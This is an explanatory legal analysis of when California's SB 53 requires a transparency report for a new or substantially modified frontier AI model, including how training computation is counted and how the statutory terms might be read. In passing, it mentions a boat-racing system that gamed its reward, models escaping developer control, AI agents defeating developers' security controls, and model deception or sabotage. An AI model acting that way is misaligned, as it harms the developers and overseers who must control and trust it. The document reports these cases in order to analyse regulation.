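# What counts as a new or substantially modified frontier model under California's SB 53

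## What does SB 53 require when a frontier model is released?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addresses the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) models trained with the most computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. One of its main requirements is that a company releasing such a model publish certain information about it. The largest companies must include a summary of the gravest risks. The duty is clear for a model built from scratch, but many releases are improvements to a model already on sale. Suppose a company releases a model in March with the required summary. In June it trains the model further, making it far better at writing software, and gives customers the improved version under the old name. Must the company publish a new risk summary?

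It must if the June version is "substantially modified", a phrase that SB 53 does not define.

SB 53 deliberately leaves a good deal to developers. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training and outside audits. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 takes a lighter approach, with flexible requirements that companies can fill in as good practice develops. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. If a release document is meant to supply that evidence, one about the March model may be a poor guide to the June model. New York and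 Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### Who must publish, and when

Subdivision (c) of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced on Public.Law, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of one that already exists. The report must appear before the deployment or "concurrently with" it.

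*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the act, defines several of those terms. A foundation model is an AI model that learned from a broad set of data, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. The models behind well-known chatbots are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations by computer chips), counting both the original training run and the developer's later training. A frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

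A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Selling subscriptions and offering the model's weights for download both count as deployment, but use by the company's own staff does not. A developer could therefore use the June version internally for weeks and would not have to publish a transparency report until it released that version to customers. However, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They submit these summaries confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

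"Concurrently" means that a developer can publish the transparency report and open the model to customers on the same day. SB 53 sets no waiting period and does not require the state to approve the release.

Short accounts of the law often omit part of this rule. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe a duty to publish each time a developer releases a new frontier model, but they don't mention modified ones. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) leaves release reports out of its list of what the law does. A reader who relied on either might conclude that the June version needs no new document, but the statute's wording rules that out.

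### What the transparency report contains

How much a developer must publish depends on its size. Every frontier developer has to give seven basic items:

- the address of its website
- a way for a person to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

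Most of this information could appear on an ordinary product page. None of it describes the model's dangers, except where a restriction on use implies one.

A large frontier developer has to add four summaries. "Large" here refers to money: the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Its transparency report must also summarise:

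- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took with this model to follow its own safety framework

Late amendments to the bill, in September 2025, created the two classes of developer by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and giving developers below it a lighter duty. The legislature's analysis of the amended bill, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls the basic version of the transparency report "substantially narrower". The legislature also dropped a requirement in earlier drafts for independent audits from 2030. Large developers must still summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A large developer that used none for a particular model would have to disclose that, but SB 53 does not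 require it to hire any.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. If a developer tests a model for political bias or for how often it invents facts, SB 53 does not require those results in the summaries.

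The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified requiring disclosure at release with an argument from the working group of academics that Newsom had convened after his veto. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and requiring disclosure at the outset makes it harder for them to conceal what they know.

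Many developers already publish a system card (sometimes called a model card), which describes a model's testing and risks, and they can use it as the transparency report under SB 53 if it contains the required information. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noted in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it already released detailed system cards with new models, that other companies had voluntarily adopted similar approaches, and that SB 53 would make such transparency practices mandatory. The committee complained that the voluntary cards varied widely in depth, which could make some models look safer than others merely because their developers had written more or less. SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because it specifies which topics a report must cover and when it must be published but sets no minimum length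 and no standard tests. Developers may also redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### The framework behind the summaries

The four summaries make sense only alongside the developer's frontier AI framework. Every large frontier developer must write and publish one, describing how it manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews those protections before deployment. Anthropic published its own, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, the four kinds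 of weapon named in SB 53, and the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or gets out of control.

SB 53 lets a developer choose the methods in its framework, but the developer must then follow the framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

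The company's duty to test the improved June version for catastrophic risk depends largely on what it promised in its framework, while the release rule in subdivision (c) determines whether it must publish a summary of those tests. A company could therefore run every test its framework calls for, conclude that the June version is not a substantial modification, and lawfully publish no new transparency report.

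### How developers make and change a model

Whether a change is substantial is partly a technical matter, so it helps to know what developers actually change.

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of the original training run, the weights are useless. The computer feeds the model huge quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake to reduce the error. After an enormous number of adjustments, the model can write an essay or a computer program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

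During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which training can resume later. Checkpoints matter under SB 53 because a developer can change the weights behind a product while keeping its name. Most customers use a model over the internet, so the developer can swap one checkpoint for another without anyone installing anything. The company in the example swapped checkpoints this way in June.

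Training after the original run is called post-training, and two common methods are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as thousands of good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The results can surprise developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a case in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game. It learned to drive in circles inside a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because that earned more points than winning the race. A few more weeks of reinforcement learning can likewise give a model habits or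 skills it didn't have when the developer last tested it.

A developer can also change the software around a model without changing its weights. A system prompt is written instructions that the model receives before the user's message, such as to keep answers short or avoid giving legal advice. Safety filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, a memory or a procedure for working through a long task. These changes can take minutes and still have large effects. A model with no tools can describe how to break into a computer network, but the same model may be able to attempt the break-in itself if a scaffold lets it run programs and connect to other machines.

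These later changes have become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which lets a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier progress came mostly from larger models and bigger original training runs. A release rule that covered only models trained from scratch would have missed much of the recent improvement. This is the best practical reason for the second half of the rule, though its drafters may have had other reasons.

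### One duty for two kinds of release

SB 53 sets the same requirements for "new" and "substantially modified" models. The seven basic items, the four summaries and the deadline are the same for both.

A developer therefore gains nothing by arguing that a heavily retrained model is an old one. Suppose the company in the example had kept its March checkpoint, put it through months of reinforcement learning and sold the result under a new name. It would have to publish the same transparency report whether the result counted as a new model or a substantially modified version of the March one. A version with only lesser changes needs no transparency report, so the requirement for a modified model depends on whether the changes are substantial.

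If a change counts as a substantial modification, what the developer has to publish depends on its size. A smaller developer has to publish a new release date and six other facts. A large one also has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments on or before the day it releases the modified version. If the large developer judges the change to be minor, its latest public summary can remain the one from March, which covers a version its customers no longer use.

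SB 53 leaves developers to make the initial decision about whether an update is a substantial modification. A frontier AI framework must cover how the developer determines that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Anthropic used the same threshold when it proposed a federal law requiring developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", and its summary of the proposal did not define the words either. Smaller frontier developers must also judge their own updates, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they apply.

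## Which models are covered, and how is training computation counted across versions?

SB 53's release rule applies only when a frontier developer deploys a frontier model. Section 22757.11 defines "frontier developer" in subdivision (h) and "frontier model" in subdivision (i). If either the developer or the model falls outside its definition, the release needs no transparency report, however much the model has changed.

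### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Subdivision (i) covers only "a foundation model", which excludes specialised systems. A program that only forecasts the weather could use any amount of computing power in training and remain outside SB 53, because it doesn't produce general output.

SB 53's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", meaning calculations on whole numbers or on numbers that can have a fractional part. Both types count equally, so a developer can't reduce its count by having the chips do simpler arithmetic. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, so slow training on a few chips counts the same as fast training on many.

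Engineers often estimate the total by counting about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 23 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5×10^11) × (2.3×10^13) operations, or roughly 7×10^25, which is about 70% of the threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the estimate for those models counts only the weights used.

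The case for thresholds of this kind is that, for years, larger training runs produced more capable models, and more capable models brought higher risks because skills such as automated hacking help attackers as well as defenders. The paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes this pattern and advises regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changes and to use other metrics alongside them. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its threshold, but its definition of a frontier model uses no other metric, so a model's performance on tests of dangerous skills does not affect whether it qualifies.

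### A running total

The count includes computation from the original training run. It also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The total therefore grows from one version to the next, regardless of name or release date, and restarts from zero only when the developer trains a new model from scratch.

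A company might train a base model with 7×10^25 operations, improve it with reinforcement learning before release, and do so again later.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7×10^25 | 7×10^25 | No |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 2×10^25 | 9×10^25 | No |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 2×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |

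The company can sell the 9×10^25 version indefinitely without publishing a transparency report. It must publish its first report when it deploys the 1.1×10^26 version, even if customers see only an update to a product they already use.

It makes more sense to treat a model as a new frontier model when it first crosses the threshold. A lawyer for the company might object that this version is neither "new", because the product is already on sale, nor a modified version of an existing *frontier* model, because its predecessor wasn't one. On that reading, the company would never have to report on this version, and the running total would have no effect in the case where it matters most.

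A model becomes a frontier model once its total training computation exceeds 10^26 operations, however small the last step. If a model stands at 9.9×10^25 operations, fine-tuning that adds 2×10^24 takes it to 1.01×10^26, and a first report is due even if the model has barely improved. A model that goes from 4×10^25 to 9×10^25 needs no report, even though its training computation has more than doubled and it may have gained dangerous skills. Every later version built on a frontier model is also a frontier model, since the total can't fall. The developer has to decide whether an update is substantial only after the model has crossed the threshold.

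The word "any" suggests that all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, though it isn't entirely clear whether the word "material" limits them too. The doubt matters only to a developer very close to the threshold, because minor fine-tuning adds very little to the total. The phrase "material modifications" helps to determine whether a model is a frontier model, while "substantially modified" in the release rule concerns whether an update needs a report.

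A company that has only begun training is a frontier developer under subdivision (h) if it "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If the company in the example planned all three stages from the beginning, it became a frontier developer on the first day of the original run. If it decided on the second round of reinforcement learning later, it became one when that round began. The date matters mainly for a large developer, which must have a published framework from then on.

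### Siblings, students and synthetic data

Developers often make several models from one base. Suppose the company takes its base model, trained with 7×10^25 operations, and makes two copies. It gives one copy 2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in programming and the other 2×10^25 in medicine. The company has now used 1.1×10^26 operations in all. But the definition concerns the computing power used to train *a* model, and the programming training was not part of the medical model's training. Each copy's count is 9×10^25, including the base, so neither is a frontier model. If the company then averaged the two copies' weights into one model, as developers sometimes do, that model would contain the results of all three training runs, and its count would arguably be 1.1×10^26.

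SB 53 doesn't directly address whether abandoned training counts toward a model's total computation. For example, a developer may use 3×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, dislike the result and start again from an earlier checkpoint. The natural reading excludes those operations because they didn't affect the weights of the model that customers receive.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher". The student costs less to run and can keep much of the teacher's ability. Suppose the teacher took 3×10^26 operations to train and the student took another 2×10^25. The student exceeds the threshold only if the teacher's training counts. Subdivision (i) counts modifications to a preceding foundation model, but a student that starts from fresh weights is not a modified teacher, so it probably falls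 outside SB 53.

Some developers, however, make a student by cutting parts out of the teacher and retraining what remains. That student is a modified version of a preceding foundation model, so its total includes all the computation counted for the teacher. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of how their developer built them.

The teacher model also has to generate the answers the student is trained on, and developers use such synthetic data in ordinary training too. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight, so a teacher with 1 trillion weights that generates 10 trillion tokens performs about 2×10^25 operations. If the new model's own training took 9×10^25 operations, adding the teacher's would bring the total to about 1.1×10^26.

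SB 53 leaves it unclear whether the computing power used to generate training data counts toward the total. The developer could argue that it doesn't, because generating data comes before training, much like collecting web pages. The opposing argument is that the count "shall include" the listed kinds of training, and a list introduced that way usually isn't exhaustive. The developer's argument seems stronger, because the definition concerns the computing power used to train the model. Reinforcement learning is a clearer case. The model generates its own attempts during training, so "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes producing those attempts as well as adjusting the weights.

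These gaps matter more now than when the European Union drafted its AI Act. At that time, the original training run accounted for 90–99% of a model's total training computation, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and post-training that teaches models to reason, along with separate "reward models" that score their attempts. Epoch AI warns that these methods can use a lot of computation and add a lot of capability, yet rules often fail to account for them. SB 53 does expressly count post-training, but it has no equivalent provision for capability that one model passes to another.

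### Models built on another company's work

If a startup downloads an open model that another company trained with 5×10^26 operations, and uses 10^21 more to fine-tune it to answer tax questions, the fine-tuned model is still a frontier model. This is because the count includes "the original training run" and subdivision (i) does not require the same company to have carried out that run.

The startup still doesn't have to publish a report, because it is not a frontier developer. Subdivision (h) requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The startup has used one hundred-thousandth of that amount. The text is clearer on this case than on any of the other hard cases, and the result fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

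The same wording leaves a gap when two companies each do a large share of the training. If one trains an open model with 7×10^25 operations and another adds 4×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations on it, so the model has no frontier developer. Unless one of them already qualifies through another model, neither owes a report, though a single company that did the same work would. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the 'large developer' threshold, but subdivision (h) doesn't mention affiliates, so two subsidiaries of one parent could try to divide the training between them. A court might well treat them as one developer, but the text doesn't require that.

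The result changes if the company doing the fine-tuning is already a frontier developer because of another model. The release rule applies when such a company deploys a new frontier model, even one it didn't train from scratch. Read literally, the rule would require a report from a large AI company that offered customers a lightly adapted version of a rival's frontier model. The legislature may not have had that case in mind.

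### Anthropic's models below the threshold

For most of SB 53's first year, outsiders could reasonably assume that the leading companies' best models were all above 10^26. In October 2025, the law firm Orrick expected the number of covered models to grow. It wrote in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and continued investment could bring more developers under the law, and it described the yearly review of the definitions as a safeguard against this "scope creep".

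On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms produced most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, which helps to explain how a model can lead the field without passing the threshold.

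The figure appears to count training computation in much the same way as SB 53. backslashN (2026) reports in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that a clarification on Twitter confirmed the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law. SB 53 did not require a transparency report when Anthropic released them, and it won't require one for an update, however large, that keeps the total at or below 10^26 operations. The duty to report critical safety incidents doesn't apply to them either, although SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

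"Most" allows exceptions, and a company remains a frontier developer if even one of its models has passed the threshold. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov found the statement consistent with Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had used less. If that guess is right, SB 53 would cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss several that were near the frontier when they came out. Kaplan's figures concern only Claude, so they don't show whether OpenAI's or Google's models pass the threshold.

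They also don't show whether Anthropic chooses to treat the smaller models as covered. Its system cards are weak evidence because it was already publishing them before SB 53. The scope of its Frontier Compliance Framework is better evidence, since Anthropic is free to extend it beyond its frontier models.

SB 53 prohibits a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework. If Anthropic's framework extends to a model below the threshold, a false claim to have followed it for that model could break the law. The separate ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could fail to cover a misleading account of a smaller model's dangers, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model.

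### How far outsiders can check a count

SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their count of training computation. The count is not among the seven basic items or the four summaries in a transparency report, and a developer whose model falls below the threshold doesn't have to file anything saying so. When a company releases a model without a report, the public can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold, the update was too minor to require a report, or the company broke the law.

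Outsiders can estimate the total from the number of weights and tokens, but companies that sell access over the internet often keep both secret. With an open model, anyone can count the weights, though not necessarily the training data. The other common method starts from the hardware. Suppose a company trains a model for 40 days on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend some of that time waiting for data, so they never average full speed. At 40% of full speed, the total is about 7×10^25. At 60%, it is about 1.04×10^26. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates could still put the model on the wrong side of the threshold by misjudging that percentage. Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that such errors have been common, at least for Claude.

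Inspectors inside the company could do better, but they may not be able to publish what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. An inspector could likewise confirm that a model's training computation is above or below 10^26 operations without giving the figure.

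Anthropic has proposed something close to this, though not for SB 53. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies, and describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The evaluators would monitor measures that include how the company allocates its computing power. That breakdown alone would not give the total training computation for any one model, but the evaluators might be able to work it out. For now, the public depends on what developers choose to disclose.

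### The state's review and a bill to lower the threshold

Section 22757.14 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but late amendments removed that power, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. The same amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

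The department must aim for definitions that are simple, let a company know before training whether the law will cover it, and are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". A threshold based on computation is simple and lets a developer plan its total in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A threshold based on test results might track danger more closely, but a company wouldn't know until after training whether the law covered it. The department must also consider whether the definition of "frontier model" still covers models at the frontier of AI development. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that it misses some.

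That evidence came after public comments on the review had closed. The California Department of Technology's web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, set a deadline of 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's article. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August. "Substantially modified" is not among the three definitions under review, so the department has no duty to clarify the term even if it recommends a different threshold.

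A broader review has moved faster. In September 2026 Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), citing apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and cases in which AI agents defeated their developers' security controls. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, followed with a report on 18 November. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists proposals for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and emergency power to shut down a model. The announcement doesn't describe the report as the review of definitions that section 22757.14 requires, and it doesn't list a new compute threshold among the proposals.

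Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower SB 53's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and rename the law the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, according to *RTFB*, a commentator's reading of the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also place outside evaluators inside the companies and strengthen enforcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor. The bill has only begun its passage through the legislature, so the threshold is still 10^26.

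If AB 1 passed and kept the current counting rule, it would resolve several of the cases above. The 7×10^25 base model and each of its siblings would be frontier models from their first release. The distilled student would qualify on its own 2×10^25 operations, whether or not its teacher's computation counted. The company that added 4×10^25 operations to someone else's model would itself become a frontier developer, while the startup with 10^21 operations would still not be one. Many more models would be frontier models from the start, and their developers would have to decide whether each later update was a substantial modification.

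## What do "new" and "substantially modified" mean in the statute?

SB 53 defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified". Section 22757.11 defines twelve other terms, including "property" and "affiliate", and no agency has the power to define the missing two by regulation. Such gaps are common in AI rules. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that the European Union's rules also tend to rely on "material" or "substantial" change without making clear when a change requires disclosure or new testing.

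A court would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read them alongside the rest of the act and consider what the legislature was trying to achieve. Section 5 of the act, which AGORA reproduces, provides that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The purposes described in the section 1 findings include greater transparency and "timely and accurate information" for the government and the public about the most advanced systems, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In a close case, section 5 therefore favours publishing a report. But the word "substantially" must still have some effect, so the act can't require a report for every update.

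### When a model is new

"New" raises fewer problems than "substantially modified", because both kinds of model require the same report. A model trained from scratch is clearly new when its developer first releases it. Models that existed for some time before customers could use them are harder to classify.

The better reading is that a model remains "new" until its developer first deploys it, and that an "existing" model is one already deployed. This fits the rest of subdivision (c), which ties the reporting duty to deployment and requires the report to give the model's release date. If "new" instead meant newly trained, a company could train a frontier model in January, let only its own staff use it, then adjust it slightly and put it on sale in June without ever publishing a report on it. The company could argue that the June model isn't new, because it has existed since January, and that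 it is only a slightly modified version of an existing model.

Developers probably did not have to publish a transparency report to keep offering models already on sale when SB 53 took effect, because those were existing models. They must publish a full report for the first substantially modified version of such a model, even if the product has never had one.

### Four readings of "substantially modified"

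"Substantially" can refer to the size of a change or to its importance. A developer could measure either by the amount of retraining, the change in the model's capabilities, the change in its risks, or whether the product has a new name or version number. Even an ordinary update can be substantial by one of these measures and not by another.

| Update | Retraining | Capability | Risk | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
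| Long retraining that adds recent news but little ability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Short training that greatly improves translation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Short training that greatly improves programming and hacking | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Light fine-tuning after which the model refuses fewer requests about weapons | No | Arguable | Yes | No |
| The same model under a new name | No | No | No | Yes |

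SB 53 doesn't set an amount of retraining that makes a modification substantial. It gives exact figures for training computation, revenue, deaths, property damage and the number of days for reporting an incident, so the omission doesn't look like an oversight. The word "modified" gives some support to measuring the amount of retraining, because it describes something a developer does to a model. The measure would also be objective, and developers near the computation threshold already need to track how many operations they use. But the amount of retraining is a poor guide to its effects. If a model took 3×10^26 operations to train, another 2×10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would add less than 1%, yet might make it far better at writing software.

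A test based on capability fits the findings better. One finding is that public trust would benefit from more information about "frontier AI capabilities". The framework must also include thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But nothing in SB 53 indicates which capabilities count or how large an improvement must be. Under this test, a model that became much better at translation would need a new report even if its risk summaries stayed almost the same. A narrow version of the test would also miss a model changed to refuse fewer requests about weapons, since it could already have given the same answers before the change. To cover that case, "capability" has to include what the model does in practice when asked.

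A test based only on risk fits the statute's wording badly, even though risk is the act's main concern and all four summaries in a large developer's report relate to it. The act uses a risk test elsewhere, counting a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the release rule has no such phrase. The words "new" and "substantially modified" also determine when smaller developers must publish reports, and those reports don't have to cover catastrophic risk at all. Under a risk-only test, a developer would have to assess an updated model to know whether its risks had changed. If it concluded that they hadn't, it would publish nothing, and the public couldn't check the assessment.

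A new name or version number is a poor test of whether a model has been substantially modified. Names are easy to see, and the release rule does use the word "version", but it covers a "substantially modified version", and relabeling unchanged weights does not modify the model. If names decided the question, a company could also avoid the rule by keeping an old one. Names are more useful as evidence. A company that advertises an update as its greatest advance in programming would struggle to persuade a court that the change was minor.

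On the most defensible reading, a modification is substantial if it considerably changes what the model can do or how it behaves, and a marked increase in catastrophic risk is enough by itself. One practical check is whether the last transparency report would seriously mislead someone about the model now on sale. On this reading, the retraining that adds recent news and the name change need no new report, but the model that is better at hacking and the model with weaker refusals both do. The translation model is a close case, and the instruction to construe the act liberally favors requiring a report.

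### "Material modifications" and AB 2013

SB 53's rule for counting training computation covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves material modifications. If "substantially modified" meant "materially modified", every round of fine-tuning would require a new report, however slight its effect. Courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words in one act to mean different things, so "substantially modified" probably requires a larger change than "material modifications" does.

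The threshold for a substantial modification shouldn't be too high, though. Before the word "modified", "substantially" more naturally means "to a considerable degree" than "for the most part". SB 53 does use the word in something like the second sense when its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", and a developer might argue that the same meaning applies to modified models. But then almost nothing short of a new model would qualify, and the second half of the release rule would add very little.

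The phrase "material modification" also appears in the rule on revising a framework, but that rule concerns changes to the document. A developer can materially change its framework or substantially modify a model without doing the other.

Another California law, AB 2013, does define a substantial modification. Passed in 2024, it requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines the term as "a new version, new release, or other update" to a generative AI product that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The definition expressly covers changes that result from retraining or fine-tuning.

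AB 2013 supports a test based on what the model can do and how well it does it. It sets no minimum amount of retraining and doesn't mention risk. A new version number alone probably isn't enough, because the phrase "other update" treats new versions and releases as kinds of update, which suggests that the condition about functionality applies to them too. A reader could argue instead that the condition applies only to an "other update", so that every new version counts.

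AB 2013's definition applies only "for purposes of this title", which is part of the Civil Code, and SB 53 is in a different code. A developer could also point out that the legislature had this definition available in 2025 and didn't copy it into SB 53. AB 2013 covers any generative AI "system or service", while SB 53 covers frontier models, so the two laws could reasonably have different thresholds. Still, a court looking for the ordinary meaning of the phrase in California's AI laws would find this definition helpful, because both laws deal with when an AI developer must update the public and use nearly the same words. A company that publishes new training-data documentation because an update is a substantial modification under AB 2013 should at least be ready to explain why SB 53 doesn't require a report on the same update.

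AB 2013 doesn't define "materially". A developer who borrowed its definition of "substantial modification" would know to look at changes in functionality and performance, but not how large those changes must be.

### How the wording developed

The vetoed SB 1047 did set numerical thresholds. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, produced a new covered model. Fine-tuning that cost over $10 million but used fewer operations produced a "covered model derivative". An unmodified copy of a covered model, or a copy that the developer combined with other software, was also a derivative.

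An earlier draft set the dividing line relative to the computing power used to train the original model. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, quotes an amendment under which a model stopped being a derivative once its fine-tuning used more than 25% of that computing power. For an original model trained with 5×10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 1.25×10^26. The fixed line of 3×10^25 also measures retraining, but it would have been only 6% of the original.

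SB 1047 could rely on such a line partly because it also regulated models on the other side. It required developers to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place for derivatives as well as covered models. SB 53 has no category of derivative, and its release rule doesn't apply to an update that isn't substantial, so where the line falls matters more.

SB 1047 also defined a "post-training modification" very broadly, as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means", including giving the model access to tools, removing safeguards and combining it with other software. SB 53 kept neither this definition nor the numerical threshold for fine-tuning. Dropping the threshold suggests that substantial modification shouldn't be measured purely by retraining. It is less clear why the drafters dropped the broad definition. They may have wanted a narrower rule, or just a shorter bill after the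 veto.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published on 7 July 2025, proposed that developers publish a system card at deployment and update it "if the model is substantially revised", a phrase it didn't define. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists an amended text of the bill dated 8 July, and Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor, welcomed newly announced amendments on 9 July. These dates are too close together to show that the legislature took its wording from Anthropic's article. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did cite the article later that month, but for its suggested revenue threshold.

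The rule in the 8 July text was nearly the same as the present one. Only large developers had to publish a transparency report, which was due before or when they deployed a new foundation model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They also had to publish a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the frontier AI framework, that described how they decided when a model was "substantially modified enough to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report".

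The July bill also let a developer reuse its earlier explanation of why it had deployed a risky model, if the rationale had not materially changed. That provision makes most sense if some releases needed a report even though the case for releasing them was much the same as before. It is only modest evidence against a test based solely on risk, because the provision applied to new models as well as modified ones and didn't survive into the final act.

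By 5 September, the legislature had changed the passage about developers' criteria to require that the framework describe how a large developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". It had also removed the reference to additional assessments and made the passage part of an item about revising the framework. The bill no longer required a description "in specific detail", only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject.

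The July text required every company that had to decide whether a modification was substantial to publish its method. The September text also covered smaller frontier developers, which had to make the same decision but didn't have to publish a method. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis describes these developers but doesn't explain how they should interpret "substantially modified". The Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the same text repeats the phrase without defining it, and elsewhere refers to transparency reports "for each model".

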